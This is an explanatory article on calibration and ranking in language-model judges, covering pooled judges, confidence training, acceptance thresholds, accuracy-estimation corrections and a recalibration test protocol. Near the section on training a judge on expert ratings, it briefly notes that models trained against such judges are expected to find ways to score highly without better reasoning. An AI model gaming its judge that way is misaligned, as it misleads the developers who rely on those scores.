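A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its vote and makes it just as useful. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. This assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is rarely true of models from the same family.

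Li tested the idea on pairs of answers with known winners, and adjusted the pooled probability with a fitted curve. The results were measured by log loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the correct answer. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, pooling all 174 judges gave a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Li describes this as halving the calibration error, although log loss also depends on discrimination.

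These losses are suspiciously low.

When a pool favours the wrong answer, it gives the right one a probability of at most 0.5, so its log loss on that question is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. On JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks, the log loss after adjustment was 0.016, so at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong, down from 26% before. A simple curve applied to one pooled score should not be able to remove so many errors. Most likely, the correct answer was nearly always recorded on the same side in the data, and the curve learned to favour that side regardless of the judges' votes. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about the value of weak judges.

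The results without the fitted curve don't have this problem, and they favour selection. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges together were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38. The full pool was also badly overconfident. Its log loss was 1.22, while assigning each answer a probability of 0.5 would have given only 0.69. The overconfidence probably arose because the method treated judges with similar errors as independent. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound in theory, but it depends on weighting them well.

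### Training a model to state its confidence

Training changes the model itself, so it may also change what the model can do. The most useful experiments therefore compare two versions with about the same accuracy.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, a training method in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees help such as a correct solution. The student learns to imitate the teacher's word probabilities. This improves the student's answers but makes it overconfident. The teacher is almost certain because it can see the solution, and the student learns to express the same certainty without seeing it.

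The remedy changes only the confidence that the student imitates. The student attempts each question several times, and its success rate replaces the teacher's stated confidence. Eight attempts were enough. If the student solves a problem on five of eight attempts, it learns to state a confidence of about 0.63. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on science questions and on tool use (choosing the right software function for a request). The two tasks used different versions of distillation.

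| Task and training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Right answer scored strictly above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, ordinary | 80.6% | 0.157 | 0.177 | 57.1% |
| Science, corrected confidence | 80.3% | 0.141 | 0.134 | 66.9% |
| Tool use, ordinary | 67.6% | 0.321 | 0.320 | 8.5% |
| Tool use, corrected confidence | 70.6% | 0.228 | 0.242 | 55.5% |

On the science questions, accuracy barely changed while the Brier score fell by about a quarter, so the model got better at stating its confidence but not at answering the questions.

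The last column counts ties as failures, which explains why the 8.5% is so low. After ordinary training, the model's average confidence on tool use was 0.996, so most pairs were probably ties. If ties count as half, as in AUROC, the ordinarily trained model would score at most 0.54 and the corrected model at least 0.555. The correction therefore improved discrimination on tool use as well as calibration, though possibly by very little. On the science questions, the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the improvement came from better ordering or just from fewer ties.

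The target is a success rate for the whole question, so training doesn't reward the model for identifying which of its attempts is the good one.

Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and after ordinary distillation, average confidence was close to 1 at every size. With corrected confidence, the average rose along with accuracy. They also report that their 8-billion-parameter model's Brier score on science questions was close to those of the leading commercial models. That comparison favours the small model, because it had trained on the same kind of question.

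The improvement partly carried over to new tasks. When the model trained on tool use and then answered chemistry questions, correcting its confidence lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.599 to 0.358, which is still poor.

Rewarding calibration directly can lower accuracy. RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that penalises a model for a poor Brier score, reached an ECE of 0.143 on the science questions, about as good as the corrected distillation. But its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the answers.

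### Predicting another judge's scores

Many tasks have no correct answer, so a success rate can't be computed for them. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to predict the scores that a stronger model, GPT-5.4, would give their answers. The scores run from 0 to 9 and cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Self-Evaluation Elicitation is a training method that alternates between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and for accurately predicting the scores GPT-5.4 gives them. In the second, the model learns the actual scores. Only the digits of the self-evaluation count towards the training loss, so this step doesn't directly train the answers.

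The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's "calibration" on one benchmark from 0.632 to 0.731 using 160 examples repeatedly. The measure is $(1 - \text{MAE}/9)^2$, so the average error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. Reinforcement learning alone, with about 5,000 examples, reached 0.675. The gains also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the answers, so the model hadn't merely learned GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But the judges may share biases, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the model is right.

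Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that the ability was mostly there before training. They note that GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five of the ten digits chosen at random. This is weak evidence, because if most scores fall in a narrow range, a model could beat 50% by favouring common scores regardless of the answer. The small number of training examples is better evidence that the ability was already there.

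The experiment also didn't hold capability fixed. Answer quality, as scored by GPT-5.4, rose from 0.644 to 0.704, so self-evaluation could have improved partly because the answers' scores became easier to predict.

### What trained confidence follows

Yax and colleagues studied what ten models learned from this kind of training. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with that probability at 0.04 on average. After training, a predictor trained along with the model reached a correlation of 0.73. Part of the increase may come from the change in how the researchers obtained the confidence.

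As described earlier, trained confidence followed accuracy only near the training data, and elsewhere followed how strongly a model favoured one option. Yax and colleagues measured this consistency as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

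When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical topics and was tested on others, its confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, its confidence correlated 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when they answered science or medical questions.

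Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how accurate it is on familiar topics much as an outside observer would, by seeing how often it succeeds. Consistency is available for any question, so it carries over to new topics. A model that strongly favours one option is usually right more often, but consistency doesn't reveal firmly held false beliefs.

Training can still help outside the original data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that CalibSFT, which trains models on confidence, raised AUROC from 0.836 to 0.877 on familiar benchmarks and lowered the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar ones. These gains are compatible with Yax and colleagues' findings, since a model could also achieve them by following consistency more closely.

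### Training a judge on expert ratings

LMCA, Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques, makes it possible to try something similar on arguments. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), the LMCA researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings. The model rates a critique with a single digit, without reasoning first, and its score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Training shifts probability towards digits near the expert's rating, so it penalizes small errors less than large ones.

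The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The ranking error on the test critiques fell every time, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. They also trained for longer on one of the splits.

| Test critiques | Before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

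The longer run used fewer critiques (262 instead of 343), so the further improvement didn't come from more data.

Rescaling every score with the same strictly increasing function can't reduce ranking error, because it leaves the critiques in the same order. But a rule that treats some critiques differently can change the order. Suppose a judge gives a weak model-written critique 0.9 and a strong human-written one 0.8. Subtracting 0.3 from the scores of all model-written critiques puts these two in the right order, even though the judge understands the arguments no better.

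The judge may have learned only to mark down the style of model-written critiques. Its gains came mostly from critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and models had written most of those. On one test split, the share of these critiques that the judge scored 0.9 or higher fell after training from 29% to zero for the 58 written by models, and from 10% to zero for the 42 written by people.

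To test this, the researchers had the judge rate reworded critiques, and the improvement remained. It mostly remained in Mandarin too, although after three passes the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The judge therefore wasn't relying on exact wording, but it could still have relied on length, structure or typical kinds of objection, which rewording and translation preserve. Measuring the ranking error among model-written critiques alone would be a better test.

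The researchers think the model already had much of the skill and that training drew it out. The size of the dataset supports this, since a few hundred numbers without explanations could hardly teach a model to follow arguments about ethics or decision theory. But if the skill was already there, asking the untrained model to reason at length did little to draw it out, lowering its error only from 0.108 to 0.100 in a separate test.

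But a few hundred ratings could teach a model what a particular expert values, such as how much to penalise a clear objection to a minor point. Learning the standards of Emery Cooper, the main rater, would lower the ranking error by adding new knowledge rather than bringing out a skill the model already had. The model could probably already follow most of the arguments, and training probably taught it which of their faults should count.

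The researchers tested only the judge's ratings, not whether it could write stronger critiques or solve related problems, so their results don't show whether it also became better at reasoning. They next plan to use such judges to train other models, and they expect those models to find ways to get high scores without reasoning any better.

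## When does poor calibration do harm, and when does poor ranking?

Poor ranking does harm whenever a user relies on a judge to pick the better answers, and poor calibration does when the user compares the judge's score with a fixed threshold or reads it as a probability.

Judge A from the earlier example gives every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85. Whether its poor calibration does harm depends on how its scores are used. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts and makes ten attempts. At least one attempt is correct 97% of the time, so a user who picks the attempt that A scores highest gets a correct answer 97% of the time. But a user who picks at random among the attempts scoring at least 0.5 gets a correct answer only 30% of the time, because all ten attempts score above 0.5.

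### Taking the highest-scored attempt

When a judge chooses among attempts at the same problem, only the order of its scores for those attempts matters. A judge that scores geometry more harshly than algebra can still make the same choices. Measures that pool all problems can therefore overstate how well a judge chooses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied a model that scores attempted fixes for real software issues. Its AUROC (the chance that a correct attempt outscores a wrong one) was 0.79 over all attempts but 0.75 among attempts at the same issue. Easier issues tended to get higher scores, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help the model choose among attempts at one issue.

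A good AUROC within each problem isn't always enough either, because only the top-scored attempt is chosen. Suppose 30% of attempts are correct and get a middling score, 68% are wrong and get a low score, and 2% are wrong but get the highest score. The AUROC is 0.97. With eight attempts, the top-scored one is correct about 81% of the time. With a hundred, there is usually at least one wrong attempt with the highest score, and the success rate falls to 13%.

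Rankings that work on one subject can fail on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak checkers. On competition maths, taking the highest-scored attempt was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among attempts that language model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, taking the highest-scored attempt was right about 43% of the time, worse than using a single verdict per attempt (46–49%).

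Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that better calibration also improves this kind of choice. They trained a small judge that reads the answering model's internal activity for all the attempts together. With 64 attempts, it raised accuracy by up to 6% over other judges. But calibration alone can't explain the gain, since rescaling all the scores in the same way doesn't change which attempt scores highest. The judge probably ranked better because it could compare the attempts with each other.

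Calibration matters more for the second use, stopping all the attempts as soon as one intermediate answer passes a threshold. In this use, the new judge reached the same accuracy as the other judges in less than half the time.

### Choosing among accepted attempts

Many judges only accept or reject. If several attempts pass, the user can submit one of them at random, and if none passes, the user has no answer. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $T$ the judge's true approval rate and $F$ its false approval rate. For a single attempt, the chance that it is both correct and accepted is

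$$a = pT$$

and the chance that it is accepted at all is

$$s = pT + (1-p)F$$

If the attempts are independent, the judge rejects all $N$ of them with probability $(1-s)^N$. Otherwise there is something to submit, and an accepted attempt is correct with probability $a/s$, however many others passed. The success rate is therefore

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar proves this formula and a version for attempts from several models. The table shows the formula's results for a problem that the model solves on 30% of attempts, with a judge that accepts 90% of the correct attempts.

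| Attempts | At least one correct | Success, 10% false approval | Success, 30% false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 54% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 56% |

With a single attempt, using the judge lowers the success rate from 30% to 27% compared with submitting the attempt unchecked, because the judge sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other to fall back on. With many attempts, the success rate levels off at $a/s$, because extra attempts increase the number of correct answers and the number of wrong answers that pass the judge by the same proportion.

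Like the generation-verification gap, this ceiling depends on only one property of the judge, the ratio of its two approval rates. Halving both rates leaves the ceiling unchanged, but reaching it then takes more attempts. A stricter threshold raises the ceiling only if it cuts false approvals by a larger factor than true approvals.

The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. On the software issues, requiring a score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method, which fits the formula to a small labelled sample, used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

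A user can also keep sampling until the judge accepts something. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that this takes $1/s$ attempts on average, or about 2.9 and 2.1 for the two judges in the table. The more lenient judge finishes sooner but is wrong more often. Their result for the remaining error implies that the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement over an unchecked attempt, is

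$$\frac{a}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(T-F)}{s}$$

The difference $T-F$ is known as Youden's $J$. It is 0.8 for the first judge and 0.6 for the second.

The formula applies to a single problem. When problems vary in difficulty, the average success rate is lower than the formula gives for the average problem. Suppose the model solves half of the problems on 60% of attempts and never solves the rest. It succeeds on 30% of attempts overall, but with the better judge and ten attempts, its success rate is about 47%, instead of the 78% it would be if all the problems were equally hard. Real problems do vary this much. Llama-3-8B succeeds on an average of 27% of attempts at competition maths problems. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time, but the measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

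### More verdicts and stronger answerers

Taking a majority of several verdicts doesn't always raise the ceiling. Iyengar drew verdicts at random from eight language model judges. On competition maths, going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so additional verdicts mostly repeated the mistake. On the science questions, a majority vote rejected more of the wrong answers, and success with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 points.

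A threshold can stop working when the answering model changes. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong maths answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. After that, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong, so this was a failure of calibration that separate thresholds could correct.

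Pass-or-fail program tests have no threshold to adjust. On one set of programming problems, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

### Accepting an answer or passing it on

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 40 dollars, and that asking a person costs 2 dollars and always settles the matter. If an answer has probability $q$ of being correct, accepting it costs $40(1-q)$ dollars on average, which is less than 2 dollars when $q$ is above 0.95. In general, with a cost $c$ for asking and a cost $L$ for a wrong answer, the user should accept when

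$$q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

This rule needs calibrated scores. If only 70% of the answers that a judge scores 0.96 are correct, accepting one costs 12 dollars on average, six times as much as asking the person. A calibrated judge with poor discrimination might give every answer 0.8, and the rule would then send them all to the person. That causes no errors, but it doesn't save any money.

A user with labelled examples can instead find a good threshold by trial, without calibrating the scores. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) does this with two judges. JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and its probability but no text, costs about 1/277 as much as the other, GPT-6 Astra. JEV compares two answers in both orders. If its average confidence in the answer it prefers reaches the threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra decides.

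Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9, the most permissive one that lost no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. They then kept it fixed for 1,610 new pairs. The system passed 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of those that JEV had got wrong. It was right on 93.4% of the new pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could do better than GPT-6 because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

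The first two rows of the table split this test by benchmark. The other two come from a live test, with each threshold chosen on 100 labelled pairs of the same kind.

| Pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | Both | GPT-6 alone | Passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mostly ordinary preferences) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (hard correctness) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
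| PPE (correctness) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers from Claude | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The savings nearly disappear where JEV is weak, but accuracy holds up because JEV's confidence is usually low when it is wrong. However, the error rate at a given confidence differs between benchmarks. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

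A threshold chosen on too few examples can also fail. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the same 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, gave a threshold of 0.7, and the system then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. For the live test, Li and colleagues required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. With about 100 labels, this stricter rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

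A less accurate judge can be the better one to ask first if it is less often confident when wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV on both RewardBench and JudgeBench, but when each judged the pairs in one order only, 68% of Gemini's JudgeBench errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 12% of JEV's. Accepting every verdict at or above that confidence would have meant accepting wrong verdicts on about 9% of all JudgeBench pairs with Gemini and 3% with JEV.

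No confidence threshold helps if confidence is unrelated to correctness. When JEV checked general responses for false claims without reference text, it agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, at an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence predicted its own errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

### Estimating how often a model is right

A developer may only want to know what share of a model's answers is correct, not which ones. Using the share that a judge approves as the estimate can give the wrong figure. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time, the judge approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, of the answers.

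This error is easy to undo if the developer knows the two rates. Writing $\theta$ for the true share and $A$ for the share approved,

$$A = \theta T + (1-\theta)F \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{A-F}{T-F}$$

Here that gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60, or 60%. The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language model judges and uses the same error rates to show that the raw approval rate can be too high or too low. This judge's approval rate overstates a model's accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%. A model that is right 20% of the time gets 42% approval, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%.

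So a judge that is far too lenient can still give a good estimate, as long as its error rates are known. Weak discrimination is harder to correct for, because the correction divides by $T-F$, and a smaller $T-F$ magnifies errors in the numerator more. A 2-point error in the approval rate shifts the estimate by 3.3 points for this judge, but by 20 points for one that accepts 50% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

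The developer also has to estimate $T$ and $F$ from answers that people have labelled, and could instead use those labels to measure the model directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction makes better use of the labels. To meet their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even with an unlimited supply of answers to judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

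### Prediction-powered estimates

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, subtracts the judge's average error without estimating $T$ and $F$. Suppose the judge approves 66% of a large set of answers. In a smaller labelled sample from the same source, it approves 67% and people mark 61% correct. The judge's approval rate is 6 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the large set is 66 − 6 = 60%.

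A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \text{judge}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the judge out. The data determine the weight, which shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative, so a bad judge does little damage.

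Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered estimates vary less than those from the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies their formulas to the judge above, with 1,000 answers that only the judge has marked, 200 that people have also labelled, and a true share of 60%.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
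|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.6 points |

With this judge, the correction makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge, and even PPI++ improves the estimate only a little. The theoretical guarantee that PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone holds only for large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce, and sets a minimum of 15 labels for its own software.

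One clear advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the labelled answers can have a different base rate. Suppose the developer labels a harder set, of which only 30% is correct. The judge approves 48% of it, which is 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 points from 66% gives 48%, although the true share is 60%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still 60%, because $T$ and $F$ haven't changed.

### When the judge treats models differently

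$T$ and $F$ don't depend on the base rate, but they can be measured once and reused for every model only if the judge errs at the same rates on every model's answers. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers from each, but 30% of the first model's wrong answers and 50% of the second's. It then approves 66% of the first model's answers and 74% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives estimated accuracies of 60% and 73%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 13.

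*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much worse cases on real exam questions. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw approval rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
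| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates increased Qwen's false lead from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ picked the right model, but it overstated that model's lead so much that its interval missed the true value.

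In biology, the judge's $T-F$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends measuring $T-F$ for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. Similar values don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate, however. In maths, the difference between the two models' values was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still showed a lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

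### Picking a judge to compare models

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) examines which metric a developer should use to choose a judge for comparing models. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction $T$ of correct answers and a fraction $F$ of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for two models. If the models' true rates of correct answers differ by $\Delta$, their approval rates differ by $(T-F)\Delta$. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones therefore shrinks a 10-point difference to 6 points. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, equals $(1+T-F)/2$, so it ranks judges by how much of the difference they preserve. Unlike ordinary accuracy, it doesn't depend on the proportion of correct answers in the labelled examples.

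Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five models that broke a rule at different rates, and checked whether a metric picked the judge that ordered the models best. The last column shows how much smaller the share of correctly ordered model pairs was, on average, with the metric's choice than with the best judge.

| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss |
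|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The simulation drew both approval rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. A developer choosing between two decent judges may gain less from balanced accuracy than the table suggests.

Balanced accuracy also ignores random variation. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of replies break a rule. The first judge catches 25% of the violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other replies, while the second catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The first has slightly higher balanced accuracy (0.61 against 0.60), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. But its false alarms make its counts noisier. When models' violation rates are near 20%, the first judge needs about a third more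 replies than the second to detect a small difference between them equally reliably. Both would order the models correctly with unlimited replies, so the second judge seems the better choice here.

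## How can a test separate calibration from capability?

A tester can give every judge the same answers, recalibrate every judge in the same way, and compare the judges before and after. Any disadvantage that disappears came from poor calibration. The remaining differences are in how well the judges tell good answers from bad ones, and the tester can check whether these correlate with the judges' size or their skill at solving the same problems.

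### The steps

1. Collect questions with several answers each, written by several models, and label every answer. Give every judge this same pool.
2. Have each judge also answer the questions and score its own answers. Keep these results as a separate set.
3. Ask for every score in one format, with one prompt.
4. Divide the questions into a fitting part and a test part. On the test part, report a ranking metric, such as AUROC, and an approval metric, such as the Brier score.
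5. Use the fitting part to recalibrate each judge, then report the approval metric on the test part again.
6. Compare the remaining differences with the judges' size and solving accuracy, within model families where possible.

Confidence measures need to be compared on the same questions because using different sets can hide a real difference. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three measures in small Qwen models: a label such as "fairly confident", a simple predictor based on the model's internal activity, and agreement among ten sampled answers. When they tested each measure on all the questions where it was available, the three had nearly the same ECE (0.036 to 0.043). The table shows the results for the 842 questions where all three were available.

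| Sign of confidence | ECE (ten bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal predictor | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The verbal labels have the lowest ECE but are the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their recalibrated values mostly stay near the base rate of 28%. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing the least informative of the three.

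The format for reporting confidence matters because the same model can seem confident in one and unsure in another. Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the models passed on 27% of those questions. Since one format may happen to suit some judges, the test is worth repeating with another.

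The tester should also decide in advance how to treat unreadable replies. Afrin and Shihab gave them a score of 0.5. As many as 21% of one judge's replies were unreadable, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made the rate vary between 2% and 11%.

If a judge will have to choose among answers to the same question, the ranking metric should include comparisons between such answers. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), nine models scored 30 of their own answers to each question. After temperature scaling, a stated verdict of 0 or 1 had the lowest ECE of four methods, at 0.005, but it favoured the right answer in only 52.2% of pairs from the same question. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 and favoured the right answer in 62.3% of pairs. P(True) was also the most useful method for weighting votes. With its weights, a vote over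 ten answers was as accurate as an unweighted majority vote over 18.6 answers. With weights from the stated verdict, ten answers were only as accurate as an unweighted vote over 11.1.

### What recalibration removes

The reason for measuring twice comes from a result by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Let $B(s)$ be the Brier score of a judge's scores $s$, and let $g$ be any rule that turns those scores into new ones. Then

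$$B(s) = \underbrace{B(s) - \min_g B(g(s))}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g B(g(s))}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible rule would remove, and the refinement error is what would remain. In the earlier split of the Brier score, the calibration error is reliability, and the refinement error is uncertainty minus resolution.

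Nobody knows the best rule, so the tester must estimate it by fitting a curve. If the curve is too simple, some miscalibration remains and looks like poor discrimination. Suppose a judge gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong one 0.5. Temperature scaling cannot move the 0.5, so the judge would keep a poor Brier score even though it separates the answers perfectly. Platt scaling could fix this. A very flexible curve, however, can fit noise in a small sample. The tester should therefore use the same type of curve and the same number of labels for every judge.

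*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth curves did better than methods that sort scores into bins. The experiments used tabular and image data, so the result may not carry over exactly to language model judges. The paper also recommends comparing a proper score, such as the Brier score, before and after recalibration, instead of ECE. A curve could bring ECE close to zero by giving every answer the base rate.

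All the answers to one question should go into the same part of the data, since otherwise the curve is fitted to labels for questions that are also in the test. Overlapping labels can easily create a false result. If Afrin and Shihab had measured the accuracy difference between domains and the change in Brier score on the same labels, their correlation would have been 0.44 instead of 0.25.

### An invented example

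Suppose two judges score the same 1,000 answers, half of which are correct. These numbers are made up.

| | Brier score before | Brier score after | Removed by recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Judge Y | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Y does better before recalibration, which supports using it when there are no labels and the user will treat the scores as probabilities. X would be a bad choice for that user, since giving every answer 0.5 would result in a Brier score of 0.25.

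X does better after recalibration. This supports using X if the user can label some answers of the same kind, or only needs to rank answers. It also shows that X originally did worse only because it was poorly calibrated, since its scores contain more information about which answers are correct.

X will probably have the higher AUROC too. If it doesn't, the tester should check whether the curve fits Y badly, though the two metrics can also disagree because they weight mistakes differently.

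Neither comparison shows that X is better at solving the problems, or that its size made it a better judge. Y's remaining loss of 0.19 might come from how it reports its scores, for example by rounding them, rather than from a lack of ability. The loss after recalibration measures how informative these particular scores are, so it can overstate how much capability a judge lacks.

### Does the remaining difference come from size?

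To test how solving skill relates to judging, the tester should have each judge try the questions in the pool before it sees any of the answers. The tester can then check whether better solvers have lower losses after recalibration, and whether each judge does better on the questions it solved. The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because larger models are usually also newer and trained differently.

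Suppose an old family has models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all with an AUROC of 0.70, and a new family has models with 8, 30 and 70 billion, all with 0.80. Size makes no difference within either family, but the rank correlation between size and AUROC across all six models is 0.79. The improvement came from whatever the developers changed between the two families.

Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base models, trained only to predict text, with chat versions of the same models. Every model assigned probabilities to the same multiple-choice options.

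| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
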